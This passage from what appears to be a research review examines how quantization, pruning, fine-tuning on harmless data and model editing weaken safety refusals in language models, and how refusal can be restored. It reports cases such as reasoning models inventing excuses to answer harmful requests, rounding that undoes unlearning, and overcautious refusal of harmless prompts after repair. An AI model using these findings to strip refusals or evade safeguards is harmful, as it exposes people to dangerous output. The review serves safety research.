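| Unpruned | 63.4% | 16% |
| Wanda, calibrated on ordinary instructions | 61.2% | 17% |
| Wanda, calibrated on refusals | 59.5% | 17% |
| Magnitude pruning | 53.6% | 60% |

With Wanda, the model kept nearly all its refusals and lost about 9% of its accuracy above chance. For this model and method, that result contradicts the survey's argument, but a test of 100 prompts could easily miss a change of less than about 10 points. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Wanda calibrated on ordinary instructions raised the attack success rate from 1% to 4%, a difference of three prompts.

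Magnitude pruning removed 52% of the model's refusals, but it also removed about 42% of its accuracy above chance. Half of the weights is also a lot to remove by this method. In *Beyond Perplexity* (2024), magnitude pruning raised perplexity on Wikipedia text only from 5.4 to 6.2 as the share of weights removed grew from 10% to 40%, but perplexity reached 7.6 at 50% and 13.5 at 60%.

Chhabra and Khalili attribute the loss of safety to a shift in the "refusal direction", the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless prompts. After quantization, this direction's cosine similarity to the original (1 means identical) stayed at 0.99 or above, whereas in the pruned Llama-2 models it fell to between 0.34 and 0.54. The pruned models also did worse on most of the prompts designed to get around refusal. But the shift doesn't predict how the models handled plain requests.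 The similarity was 0.35 after pruning with Wanda calibrated on refusals and 0.34 after magnitude pruning, yet the attack success rates were 17% and 60%.

Lighter pruning sometimes increased refusal. In *Pruning for Protection*, Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) pruned the attention layers of three models with 7 billion weights, using Wanda, and tested them on 225 harmful tasks wrapped in ten misleading framings. Llama-2-chat refused more often than the unpruned model after losing 10% or 20% of its attention weights, but less often after losing 30%. Vicuna 1.3's refusal rate rose moderately, and Mistral's hardly changed.

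The pruning in this experiment was mild. Attention layers hold about a third of Llama-2-7B's weights, so pruning 20% of the attention weights removes only about 6% of the model. At 20%, the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 48.3% to 47.5%. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell more, from 19.7% to 18.2%, and to 15.5% when 30% of the attention weights were pruned. Hasan and colleagues suggest that pruning helps the model ignore the misleading framing. A general increase in caution could also explain the extra refusals. Testing the pruned models on harmless requests in the same framings would help distinguish the two explanations.

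On another set of harmful requests in the same framings, the unpruned Llama-2 refused 5,699 times out of 5,720, and the pruned versions refused between 5,695 and 5,706 times. This suggests that pruning left refusal intact on these requests, but the unpruned model already refused 99.6% of the time, so there was almost no room for improvement.

Ordinary pruning can lose refusals that a different choice of weights would have kept, even when the amount removed is the same. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) compared three pruning methods at a ratio of 0.3. In all three models tested, a method that tries to keep the structures involved in refusal led to more refusals than ordinary pruning or random removal, with refusal rates up to 50% higher than with ordinary pruning.

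### Six abilities under the same cut

Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) made the broadest recent comparison in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*. They pruned four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights by removing whole blocks, the repeated groups of layers that make up a language model. They chose the blocks that changed their input least, then measured six abilities in each pruned model. The table shows the share of the original score that remained, after correcting for chance on the knowledge and safety tests.

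| Ability | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | SmolLM2-1.7B | OLMo-2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 0% | 0% | 5% | 4% |
| Mathematics | 7% | 0% | 6% | 2% |
| Structured output | 6% | 4% | 21% | 49% |
| Knowledge | −5% | 24% | 68% | 9% |
| Safety | 39% | 37% | 29% | 64% |
| Following instructions | 43% | 20% | 33% | 66% |

Safety was among the sturdier abilities in every model. A likely reason is that the test counted an answer as a refusal if a typical refusal phrase appeared near the start, while a correct function call or calculation needs many steps to go right. If each of 20 steps still works 90% of the time, all 20 succeed only 12% of the time.

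Pruning still reduced the models' refusal rates on unsafe prompts from 66–97% to 29–51%. Dhoka and colleagues didn't check whether the other answers were harmful, so some may be broken text. Either way, pruning damaged refusal, but not disproportionately.

Engineers often follow such a cut with a short round of fine-tuning, called healing. Dhoka and colleagues used a million tokens for this, divided evenly among six kinds of data, including refusals. Safety scores, before correction for chance, returned to 96% to 104% of their original values, but mathematics scores recovered to only 15% to 38%.

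The safety score averages the share of unsafe prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts answered, so it can stay nearly the same when a model becomes more or less cautious. Qwen originally refused 97% of the unsafe prompts and 51% of the harmless ones. After healing with a mixture that contained no refusal data, it refused 50% of the unsafe prompts and 6% of the harmless ones. Its safety score was still 99% of the original, because the increase in harmless prompts answered nearly offset the drop in unsafe prompts refused.

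### Whether safety has weights of its own

Ordinary pruning tries to keep the weights that matter for ordinary text, so it should tend to spare the weights behind refusal if they also support general ability. Many weights do seem to serve both purposes. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights most important for refusal, including those that ordinary tasks also need, accuracy fell to about 35%, no better than guessing. Li and Kim classed about 71% of the units in Llama-2 and 85% of those in Llama-3 as contributing to both safety and general ability, but they counted every unit that was neither redundant nor specific to one of the two.

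*Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) found that over 90% of the neurons most active on ordinary prompts were also among the most active on harmful ones. The overlap is unsurprising, since a model has to process a request before refusing it, and a neuron can be active without being necessary for refusal.

In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether a search for safety weights finds the same ones when it uses different harmful prompts. They ran published search methods on ten sets of prompts and divided the number of weights found every time by the number found at least once, so a perfectly stable region would score 1. The two methods that rate individual weights scored between 0.28 and 0.72, and between 0.15 and 0.37 after excluding weights that also mattered for ordinary tasks. They conclude that a well-defined safety region may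 not exist, or that current methods can't find it reliably.

Their measure is strict because a weight counts as shared only if all ten searches find it. Suppose 80% of the weights each search finds are common to all ten, and the other 20% are unique to that search. The score would then be 0.8/(0.8 + 10 × 0.2), or 0.29. A low score is therefore compatible with a large common core. By comparison, ten unrelated selections of 1% of the weights would share almost none. The results are better evidence against a sharp boundary around the safety weights than against any concentration of safety in particular weights.

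Some weights may also be specific to unsafe answers. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that pruning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reduced the average harmfulness of its answers to adversarial prompts from 0.28 to 0.002 on a standard scale. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), Si, Li and colleagues removed about 3% of the weights in Mistral-7B, choosing those most active in unsafe answers relative to safe ones. Unsafe answers fell from 22.8% to 1.2%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 22.7% to 46.0%.

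Si and colleagues got that result by pruning in stages and searching for the best sequence of cuts. When they removed 3% uniformly in one pass, the model's score for general usefulness fell from 8.1 to 2.7, so even 3% can be a large cut. How concentrated refusal is may also depend on how developers train the model, and *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) proposes training that spreads refusal across more neurons.

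## Fine-tuning on harmless data

Fine-tuning is meant to change a model's answers, for example so that a support assistant adopts a company's style, whereas quantization and pruning are meant to preserve them. Fine-tuning also moves the weights in a coordinated way, because every change follows the slope of the new training loss. Damage to refusal is therefore less surprising after fine-tuning than after quantization. But the training data can look so ordinary that a developer wouldn't think to test for such damage.

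*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) credits Qi and colleagues with finding in 2023 that fine-tuning on seemingly harmless data can weaken safety. The 2023 experiments covered Llama-2-7B-chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model that OpenAI let its customers fine-tune. Each model made one pass through a public set of everyday instructions with answers, either Alpaca, which has about 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model, or Dolly, which has about 15,000 from Databricks. After Alpaca, the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer rose from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama-2. After Dolly, it rose to 23.9% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 12.1% in Llama-2. Refusal weakened unevenly across topics, and requests about malware and fraud were among the most affected.

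### A hundred examples

Guo and colleagues ran the most detailed recent study. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each as released, after training on 256 further safety examples, and after training on about ten thousand. They fine-tuned these models on 100 to 5,000 examples from Alpaca or Dolly, with two random seeds. They then used GPT-4o mini to judge the models' answers to HEx-PHI, a standard set of harmful requests.

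Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate (ASR) of the released Llama model from 6.2% to 75.4%, and that of the Qwen model from 7.3% to 63.6%. Fine-tuning on Dolly raised them to 66.9% and 73.6%. The ASRs of the versions with extra safety training rose from zero to between 59.6% and 85.7%, so even ten thousand extra refusals gave little protection. The ASR of a Llama version trained to refuse by direct preference optimization rose from zero to 67.0%. Chance can't explain rises this large, since the ASRs in a second set of Llama results for 100 random Alpaca examples differ from the first set by only 1 to 4 points.

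The measured damage depends on the test prompts. On StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, the Llama version with ten thousand extra examples refused 90.5% before the harmless training and 47.0% after. The released model refused 44.8%. On this test, the harmless training undid nearly all of the gain from the extra safety training but did not push the refusal rate below the released model's.

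Other recently trained skills declined much less than refusal did. Guo and colleagues first trained copies of the models on science questions. Training these copies on 100 Alpaca examples then lowered Llama's accuracy on the questions from 90.9% to 77.4% and Qwen's from 96.1% to 91.4%. In a similar test, the models wrote answers to questions about news articles, and a program scored their word overlap with reference answers. Llama's score fell from 46.2 to 39.8 and Qwen's from 39.4 to 37.9. The news test is easier to compare with refusal tests because both use written answers, but word overlap can miss errors, since a wrong answer can share most of its words with the right one.

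### Was it a small change?

Training changes the weights in steps. At each step, a program takes a small batch of examples and computes the gradient g, which points in the direction where the loss rises fastest. It then moves the weights the opposite way,

θ ← θ − ηg,

where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. One pass through the data is an epoch. The 100-example runs lasted five epochs in batches of 20, which makes 25 updates, with a learning rate of 0.00005.

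AdamW, the usual optimizer for this work, rescales the gradient so that each update moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate. If Guo and colleagues used it, their 25 updates could not have moved any weight by much more than 0.00125. Rounding to the 4-bit grid in the earlier example, which has steps of 0.02, can move a weight by up to 0.01, eight times as far.

However, the training affected much more than refusal. The run that raised Llama's ASR to 75.4% also cut its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. The table shows the released versions of both models after training on Alpaca. The last two columns give the share of refusals lost and the share of MMLU accuracy lost, counting only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing.

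| Model and training | ASR | MMLU | Refusals lost | Knowledge lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 6.2% | 68.6% | – | – |
| Full fine-tuning, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% | 74% | 31% |
| Full fine-tuning, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% | 69% | 93% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% | None | 1% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% | 41% | 8% |
| Qwen, original | 7.3% | 74.3% | – | – |
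| Full fine-tuning, 100 examples | 63.6% | 69.7% | 61% | 9% |
| Full fine-tuning, 5,000 examples | 57.9% | 50.6% | 55% | 48% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 4.5% | 74.2% | None | 0% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 9.1% | 71.7% | 2% | 5% |

The best-known Llama figure is a poor example of a harmless adjustment that hurts safety, because the run also badly damaged the model, which lost nearly a third of its measurable knowledge. Refusal still suffered more than knowledge in that run, but after 5,000 examples knowledge suffered more, and Llama's MMLU score was close to chance. Qwen's 100-example run is better evidence that safety is disproportionately fragile, because the model lost 61% of its refusals and only 9% of its knowledge.

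LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a gentler and cheaper way to fine-tune. It leaves each weight matrix W fixed and trains an addition to it,

W′ = W + (α/r)BA,

where B and A are thin matrices, r is their shared inner dimension and α is a scaling factor. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and r = 32, which is the value that Guo and colleagues used, LoRA trains about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

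With 100 examples, LoRA left both refusal and knowledge intact in the released models, but in the Llama version with 256 extra safety examples, the ASR rose from zero to 24.5% while the MMLU score rose by a point. With 5,000 examples, the released Llama model lost 41% of its refusals and 8% of its knowledge. So refusal can decline sharply while general ability stays nearly intact, but this doesn't happen in every model. After the same training, Qwen lost slightly more knowledge than refusal. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also reports substantial damage to safety under LoRA, in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, after training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

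### The case against the settings

Kim and colleagues argue that poor training settings cause much of the reported damage. They varied the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and gradient accumulation (adding up the gradients of several batches before each update). Models learn more slowly with gentler settings, so they trained those models for more epochs. The table compares their default settings with the best ones they found.

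| Model and data | ASR, default | ASR, tuned | Harmless prompts handled, default | Harmless prompts handled, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat, Dolly | 16.0% | 4.6% | 80.5% | 74.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, Alpaca | 18.5% | 8.1% | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Dolly | 63.5% | 13.3% | 88.6% | 80.0% |
| Phi-3 (3B), Dolly | 49.0% | 18.3% | 82.9% | 77.6% |

Better settings removed between 56% and 79% of the harmful answers without preventing the model from learning. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers to general questions out of 10, the Llama model trained on Dolly scored 4.9 with those settings and 4.5 with the defaults. The model trained on Alpaca scored slightly lower with the better settings, at 4.7 compared with 5.0.

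The improvement is probably somewhat smaller than the table suggests. The tuned models' success rate on harmless prompts also fell by 5 to 9 points, so part of the gain may come from general caution. The Llama figures come from phrase matching, and the list of phrases that mark an answer as safe includes "illegal" and "Hello!", which a harmful answer can easily contain. Kim and colleagues also seem to have picked the best settings using the same scores they report, which would make the improvement look larger. The change was in the same direction when GPT-4o graded harm from 1 to 5, with Llama-2's average falling from 1.59 to 1.34 on Dolly.

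This objection applies to the 100-example result. Guo and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005 for full fine-tuning, 2.5 times the rate they used for safety training. At that same rate, Kim and colleagues found that the ASR rose sharply early in training and stayed high. The 2023 experiments on Llama-2 used a learning rate of 0.00002 and batches of 128, so a pass through Alpaca took about 400 updates, and the ASR reached 16.1%. In Llama 3.1, the ASR reached 75.4% after 25 updates at the higher learning rate.

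The two models differ, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learning rate. The rate could still plausibly matter, because AdamW's first update moves almost every weight by the full learning rate, however small its gradient, unless the engineer raises the rate gradually from near zero. These crude early steps make up a large part of a 25-update run. Repeating the 100-example run at 0.00002 would show how much of the collapse they cause.

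Even with better settings, the tuned models still gave harmful answers to between 4.6% and 18.3% of the requests. Kim and colleagues also have evidence that it takes a smaller weight change to damage refusal than to damage usefulness. They added random noise to a model's weights, and at a standard deviation of 0.004 its refusals had disappeared while its usefulness score was declining slowly. Phrase matching may exaggerate the early loss of refusals, because it counts rambling as compliance. Among their fine-tuned models, those whose weights had moved further from the original also tended to have a higher ASR. Averaging the weights with earlier ones during training, which keeps the model near its starting point, reduced the ASR after fine-tuning on Dolly to 2.7%. On this reading, better settings help because they keep the weights closer to the original.

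### Which examples the data contains

Even with the same training settings, the choice of dataset affects the attack success rate (ASR). Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on samples from ORCA, a Microsoft instruction dataset that includes multi-step reasoning problems. The ASR was 0% after 15,000 examples and 0.2% after 50,000. Samples of about the same size from Dolly and Alpaca had raised it to 16.0% and 18.5%. Both ORCA models scored within 0.2 points of the Alpaca model on MT-Bench.

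Examples within one dataset also differ greatly in their effects. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) scored every example by whether training on it would push the weights toward those of a deliberately unsafe model or those of a safer one. They then sorted the examples by score into groups of 1,000 and fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each group.

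| Model and data | ASR, highest-risk 1,000 | ASR, middle 1,000 | ASR, lowest-risk 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly | 71.3% | 10.2% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | 50.9% | 18.7% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Dolly | 79.8% | 37.5% | 4.7% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, Dolly | 45.3% | 5.5% | 0.4% |

All the examples are harmless, and each row uses the same amount of data and the same settings. A developer who happens to train on examples from the top of the ranking gets a very different model from one who trains on examples from the bottom. *DataShield* (2026), which uses another scoring method, reports that training on the 1,000 lowest-risk examples made models safer than they were originally.

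Guo and colleagues found a much weaker effect. They fine-tuned the released Llama model on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients were least like those of harmful training data, and its attack success rate still rose to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. A second selection method gave 66.7%. For the version with ten thousand extra safety examples, that second method led to a higher attack success rate than random choice (70.6% against 63.4%). They conclude that avoiding risky examples reduces the damage but can't prevent it.

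Different settings may explain the disagreement. Wang and colleagues used LoRA, which limits how the weights can change. When they applied their ranking to full fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.000005, a tenth of the rate in the 100-example experiments, the ASR was 10.7% for the riskiest group and 2.6% for the safest. Fine-tuning with LoRA or a low learning rate seems to damage refusal mainly when the examples move the weights in a harmful direction, whereas more aggressive fine-tuning seems to damage it with almost any examples.

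### Similarity to the safety data

*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that refusal fails more easily when the fine-tuning data resembles the data that taught the model to refuse. It argues that safety training on a narrow range of examples teaches a narrow behavior, which later training on similar material can overwrite.

Because companies rarely publish their safety data, the researchers trained the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B themselves, on 52,000 ordinary conversations mixed with 1,000 or 5,000 refusals. To choose the refusals, they used cosine similarity to compare a model's internal representation of each one with its representations of the later training data. One set of models got the most similar refusals, another got the least similar, and a third got a random selection. The researchers then fine-tuned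 all of the models on Alpaca or on SAMSum, which contains about 16,000 chat conversations with summaries.

| Model, refusals, later data | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 5,000, Alpaca | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| 7B, 5,000, SAMSum | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| 7B, 1,000, Alpaca | 48.3% | 56.3% | 45.3% |
| 7B, 1,000, SAMSum | 55.0% | 48.7% | 47.7% |
| 13B, 5,000, Alpaca | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% |
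| 13B, 5,000, SAMSum | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% |
| 13B, 1,000, Alpaca | 56.0% | 59.3% | 50.3% |
| 13B, 1,000, SAMSum | 85.7% | 80.0% | 77.0% |

In all eight rows, the model with the least similar refusals gave fewer harmful answers than the one with the most similar. That consistency is better evidence than any single gap, because the percentages are consistent with a test of 300 prompts, where a difference of 3 to 5 points is about one standard error. The random refusals in the middle column fit the theory less well, because in three of the four Alpaca rows they led to more harmful answers than the most similar refusals did.

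The largest gap, 10.3 points, also overstates the effect of fine-tuning, because the 13B models with 5,000 similar refusals were already less safe before the later training. They averaged 16.7% harmful answers, against 10.3% for the models with the least similar refusals. Similarity probably matters, but it accounts for only a few points, while the later training raised harmful answers by 24 to 65 points in these models. The number of refusals made a bigger difference. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the 7B model gave 32.3% harmful answers if it had trained on all 7,774 available refusals, and 56.3% if it had trained on a random 1,000.

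The ORCA result also fits poorly with this explanation. Kim and colleagues measured each dataset's similarity to a public set of safety examples, on a scale where 1 means identical structure. ORCA was the most similar, at 0.013, yet it did the least damage. Dolly scored 0.002 and Alpaca 0.005. But all three scores are close to zero, and Kim and colleagues used a different measure and different safety data from Hsiung and colleagues, so the result gives some reason to doubt the explanation but doesn't refute it.

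### More data and larger models

With full fine-tuning, 100 examples weakened refusal about as much as 5,000 did, although knowledge kept declining with more examples. With LoRA, refusal weakened gradually as the number of examples grew. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained Qwen3-8B with LoRA on 3,000 to 50,000 Alpaca examples. The final safety score, given by a separate reward model, fell from 3.8 with the smallest set to −0.3 with the largest. Every run made ten passes over its data, so larger sets also meant more updates.

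They also tracked the model during a single run on 5,000 Dolly examples. The weights moved fastest at first, but the safety score fell only from 5 to 4. Later the movement slowed and the score dropped below 1. This fits the safety basin described earlier, in which refusal holds while the weights move some distance and then fails abruptly. A developer who tests safety early in a long run could therefore get a reassuring result shortly before the collapse.

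It's unclear whether refusal is more robust in larger models. Wang and colleagues ranked examples by risk using Qwen3-8B, then fine-tuned larger versions on the riskiest 1,000. The attack success rate was 55.1% in the 14B model and 28.9% in the 32B model. Size may protect refusal, or a ranking made for one model may find fewer of the examples that are risky for another. Hsiung and colleagues found the opposite pattern in Llama-2. When all the available refusals were used, fine-tuning on SAMSum raised the share of harmful answers from 3.3% to 29.7% in the 7B model and from 9.0% to 53.3% in the 13B model.

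Some models that developers fine-tuned for medical use are less safe than the general models they started from. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) tests medical safety in Japanese conversations of several turns, and compares two medical models with the Qwen3 models they were fine-tuned from. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 at 8 billion weights and from 6.40 to 4.85 at 32 billion, so the larger model lost more but remained slightly safer. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), the medical models Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than their general counterparts, UltraMedical was consistently safer, and the result for MedGemma depended on its size. Developers of medical models may also add safety data, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of harmless data.

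### Models trained to reason

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Developers often make them by fine-tuning an ordinary chat model on harmless mathematics, science or programming data. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) compared published reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights to the chat models they came from. On the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, the chat models had attack success rates below 5%, while the reasoning models had rates of 60% to 95%.

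Some of those answers may be only mildly harmful, because the threshold was a grade of 2 on a scale from 1 to 5. But the pattern holds whether developers used supervised examples, reinforcement learning or both. One of the affected models, s1.1-7B, was trained on just 1,000 examples.

These models could still recognize harmful requests. When Yong and Bach asked them directly whether each request was safe, the models correctly labeled 95% to 99% as unsafe. In their chains of thought, the models often noted the problem and then made an excuse, for instance that someone asking how to steal card details was probably a security tester. Such excuses appeared in 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, so they explain only part of the change.

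Reasoning training improves mathematics while refusal collapses, but the training targeted mathematics, so this contrast doesn't show that refusal is disproportionately fragile. A fair comparison would be between refusal and another ability that the training didn't target. Preventing the damage also took little data. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B with 50 safety examples added to the original 1,000, and the new model refused over 95% of harmful requests without losing reasoning ability.

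### Ten examples to bring refusal back

Guo and colleagues also tried to repair their models with safety examples after the harmless training. Ten examples returned the ASR to 0% in both model families after the 100-example run, and 50 were enough after the 5,000-example run. They infer that fine-tuning had disconnected what the model needed to refuse from its output, rather than erasing it. Their curvature measurements and experiments on the model's activations support this. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2026) similarly argues that fine-tuning shifts safety behavior instead of erasing it.

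A quick recovery could also mean that refusal is easy to learn. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would have to give the same ten examples to a comparable model that had never had safety training. The closest available figure comes from Hsiung and colleagues, whose 7B model still gave harmful answers to 21.7% of requests after training that included 1,000 random refusals. This suggests that ten examples would not be enough for a model without safety training, but the comparison is loose because their refusals were mixed into a much larger set of conversations.

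In a second test, Guo and colleagues left the weights unchanged and made the fine-tuned Llama models begin every answer with an apology such as "I'm sorry". The ASR fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in the version with 256 extra safety examples and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with ten thousand. This is weaker evidence that safety survived, since any model that continues text sensibly will tend to follow an apology with a refusal.

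The repaired models may also have become overcautious. Testing them on harmless requests would show whether they had. Scores on general tests mostly changed little after the 50-example repair, but accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, fell by 10.6 points in one Llama version and 13.0 in one Qwen version.

Refusal was often the first ability lost in these experiments, but it was far easier to restore than knowledge or mathematical ability. Full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples had cut the MMLU score of the Llama version with 256 extra safety examples from 66.5% to 30.6%, and the repair raised it only to 32.7%. This is unsurprising, since the 50 refusals used in the repair don't cover the subjects MMLU tests. Pruned models also recovered their refusals after a short round of fine-tuning, but they recovered little of their mathematical ability.

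## Narrow fine-tunes and model edits

A model may learn to refuse from only a few thousand similar examples. If such narrow training makes behavior fragile, other narrowly trained changes should be fragile too, including those unrelated to safety. Researchers have tested this on unlearning, which is further training meant to remove the influence of particular texts, and on edits to single facts.

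"Narrow" can mean that the training data covered little, that only a few weights changed, or that the weights changed only slightly. Rounding affects these three cases differently.

### What rounding does to a small change

Suppose a quantizer rounds weights to multiples of 0.01, and training has raised each weight by 0.0005, a twentieth of that spacing. Rounding erases this change in most weights. For example, a weight that moved from 0.0312 to 0.0317 rounds to 0.03 either way. But a weight that moved from 0.0348 to 0.0353 crossed the midpoint at 0.035, so its rounded value jumps from 0.03 to 0.04.

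If the weights lie evenly between grid points, 5% of them cross a midpoint, and the rounded value of each changes by a full 0.01. The average change is 5% of 0.01, or 0.0005, exactly as before rounding. The cost is noise, because most weights show no change and a few show far too much. The standard deviation per weight is

0.01 × √(0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.0022.

The noise matters less when more weights act together, because it grows only with the square root of the number of weights, while the trained change grows in proportion to that number. Summed over 10 weights, the trained change is 0.005 and the noise is about 0.007, which is enough to hide the change. Over 10,000 weights, the change is 5 and the noise is only 0.22.

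This calculation assumes that rounding affects each weight independently and that all the changes push the model's output in the same direction. If instead 5,250 of the 10,000 weights push the output up and 4,750 push it down, the net change is 0.25, barely more than the noise.

For N weights that each move by d on a grid with step s, the ratio of change to noise is

√(N · d / (s − d)).

When d is much smaller than s, this depends mainly on the total movement N · d, measured in grid steps. Changing only a few weights is therefore not a disadvantage if they move far enough. Moving 500 weights by a full step of 0.01 also gives a total change of 5, and rounding adds no noise.

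The ratio also shows why 4 bits can be much worse than 8. Suppose training moves 4,096 weights by 0.00002 each. The change is twice the noise on the earlier 4-bit grid, which has steps of 0.02, and nearly nine times the noise on the 8-bit grid, which has steps of 0.0011.

### Unlearning undone by rounding

The best-known evidence that rounding can undo training comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. In one experiment, they tried to make a model trained on the Harry Potter novels forget them. They used gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training by making the text less probable, and negative preference optimization, which treats the text as a rejected answer. They combined these methods with two constraints that protected the model's knowledge of related material from a fan encyclopedia. One constraint kept training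 the model on that material, and the other kept its predictions on that material close to the original model's.

The table shows how closely each model's continuations of passages from the novels matched the real text, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Uncompressed | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Trained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent, continued training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 |
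| Gradient ascent, matched predictions | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Negative preference, continued training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 |
| Negative preference, matched predictions | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

The unlearning survived at 8 bits, but at 4 bits three of the four models could again recite much of the novels. Rounding also repaired side effects of the unlearning. For the model unlearned with gradient ascent and matched predictions, the score on the related material rose from 33.7 to 51.3, close to the original model's 50.5 at 4 bits. In a similar experiment with news articles, GPTQ and AWQ restored about as much as plain rounding.

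Across both experiments, Zhang and colleagues report that models unlearned with a constraint kept an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge before 4-bit rounding and 83% after. The 83% seems to use the compressed original model as its baseline. For example, they report 89% for gradient ascent with matched predictions, which is 75.6 divided by the compressed original's 85.3. Dividing by the uncompressed original's 99.8 gives 76%. With the uncompressed baseline, the average after rounding is about 62%, still about three times the average before rounding.

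Their explanation is that unlearning moves the weights so little that the original and unlearned models round to nearly the same values. They add that a weight must move by more than the rounding step to change its rounded value. That condition is too strict, since a move that large guarantees a change but a smaller one can also cause it. *QUAIL* (2026), another paper on unlearning, says instead that a small move is likely to leave the rounded value unchanged.

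But if the average change survives rounding, it isn't obvious why the unlearning didn't. The constraints may be the reason. Training that has to remove knowledge of the novels but keep knowledge of an encyclopedia about the same characters can't make the most direct changes, and the changes it does make may largely offset each other. The net effect could then be as small as in the example with 5,250 weights pushing against 4,750. Unconstrained gradient ascent fits this explanation, because its scores stayed at zero after 4-bit rounding. But it also destroyed the model's knowledge of the related material, so its changes may just have been larger.

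Zhang and colleagues tested a behavior close to refusal, using a model trained to reply "I do not know the answer" to questions about certain famous people. The training lowered the model's score on those questions from 76.4 to 25.7. Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised the score to 47.3, reversing about 43% of the drop.

Ordinary safety training appears sturdier. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, still refused most harmful requests after its weights were quantized to 4 bits. Unlearning is probably an extreme case, because it uses very low learning rates and constraints that keep the model close to the original.

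### Larger changes in fewer places

If small movements are the problem, larger ones should survive rounding. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold, to 0.0001, and updated only the parts of the network with the largest gradients on the text to be forgotten. This changed fewer weights than before, but the change was far more durable. With gradient ascent and matched predictions, the recitation score was 16.6 before 4-bit rounding and 16.4 after. But with gradient ascent and continued training, the model's scores on tests of factual knowledge and truthfulness fell almost to zero.

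Two later papers also propose concentrating the change. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) attributes the problem to small updates spread over all the weights and recommends LoRA instead. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) updates a few selected layers and reports that a larger share of the edited weights then change their rounded value. That measure inherently favors concentrated updates, because if training moves half as many weights twice as far, the share that changes doubles but the number that changes stays the same.

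In at least one experiment, unlearning mostly survived rounding. Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, made Llama-3 8B unlearn hazardous knowledge and compressed the model to 4 bits with AWQ. With two of the three unlearning methods, the model scored between 24% and 28% on a test where guessing would score 25%, whether they compressed it before or after unlearning.

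One of those methods, which scrambles the model's internal representation of the unwanted material, failed when Zhang and colleagues tried it on the novels. Rounding to 4 bits raised the recitation score from 14.2 to 50.5. It also raised the score on related material from 0 to 41.8, so it partly repaired a model that unlearning had broken. The other method, gradient ascent combined with training on unrelated text, left Llama-3 with about 42% on MMLU, the general knowledge test, compared with about 59% for compressed models with only a few edited facts. A change that damaging was probably large enough to survive rounding. Zhang and colleagues similarly attribute the disagreement to the earlier study not considering how much useful knowledge the models kept.

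### Whether edited facts last

Model editing is narrow in a different way, because it targets single facts and often only a few layers. Kolbeinsson and colleagues edited 50 facts at a time in Llama-3 8B, using MEMIT (a method that calculates a weight change for many facts at once), ordinary fine-tuning or LoRA. They also compressed the model, either before or after editing, and scored the edits from 0 to 1. With the quantizer AWQ at 4 bits, the three methods scored between 0.93 and 1.00 in the better order, and the worse order lowered scores by at most 0.08. With GPTQ, they scored only 0.58 to 0.84 even in the better order, which was to edit first. Whether a narrow change survives 4-bit rounding can therefore depend on the quantizer.

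The order mattered more with pruning. When the Wanda method removed a quarter of the weights, the score for MEMIT edits differed by 0.24 between pruning first and editing first. The MMLU score was the same to two decimal places in both orders, so the loss of edits could not be detected from it.

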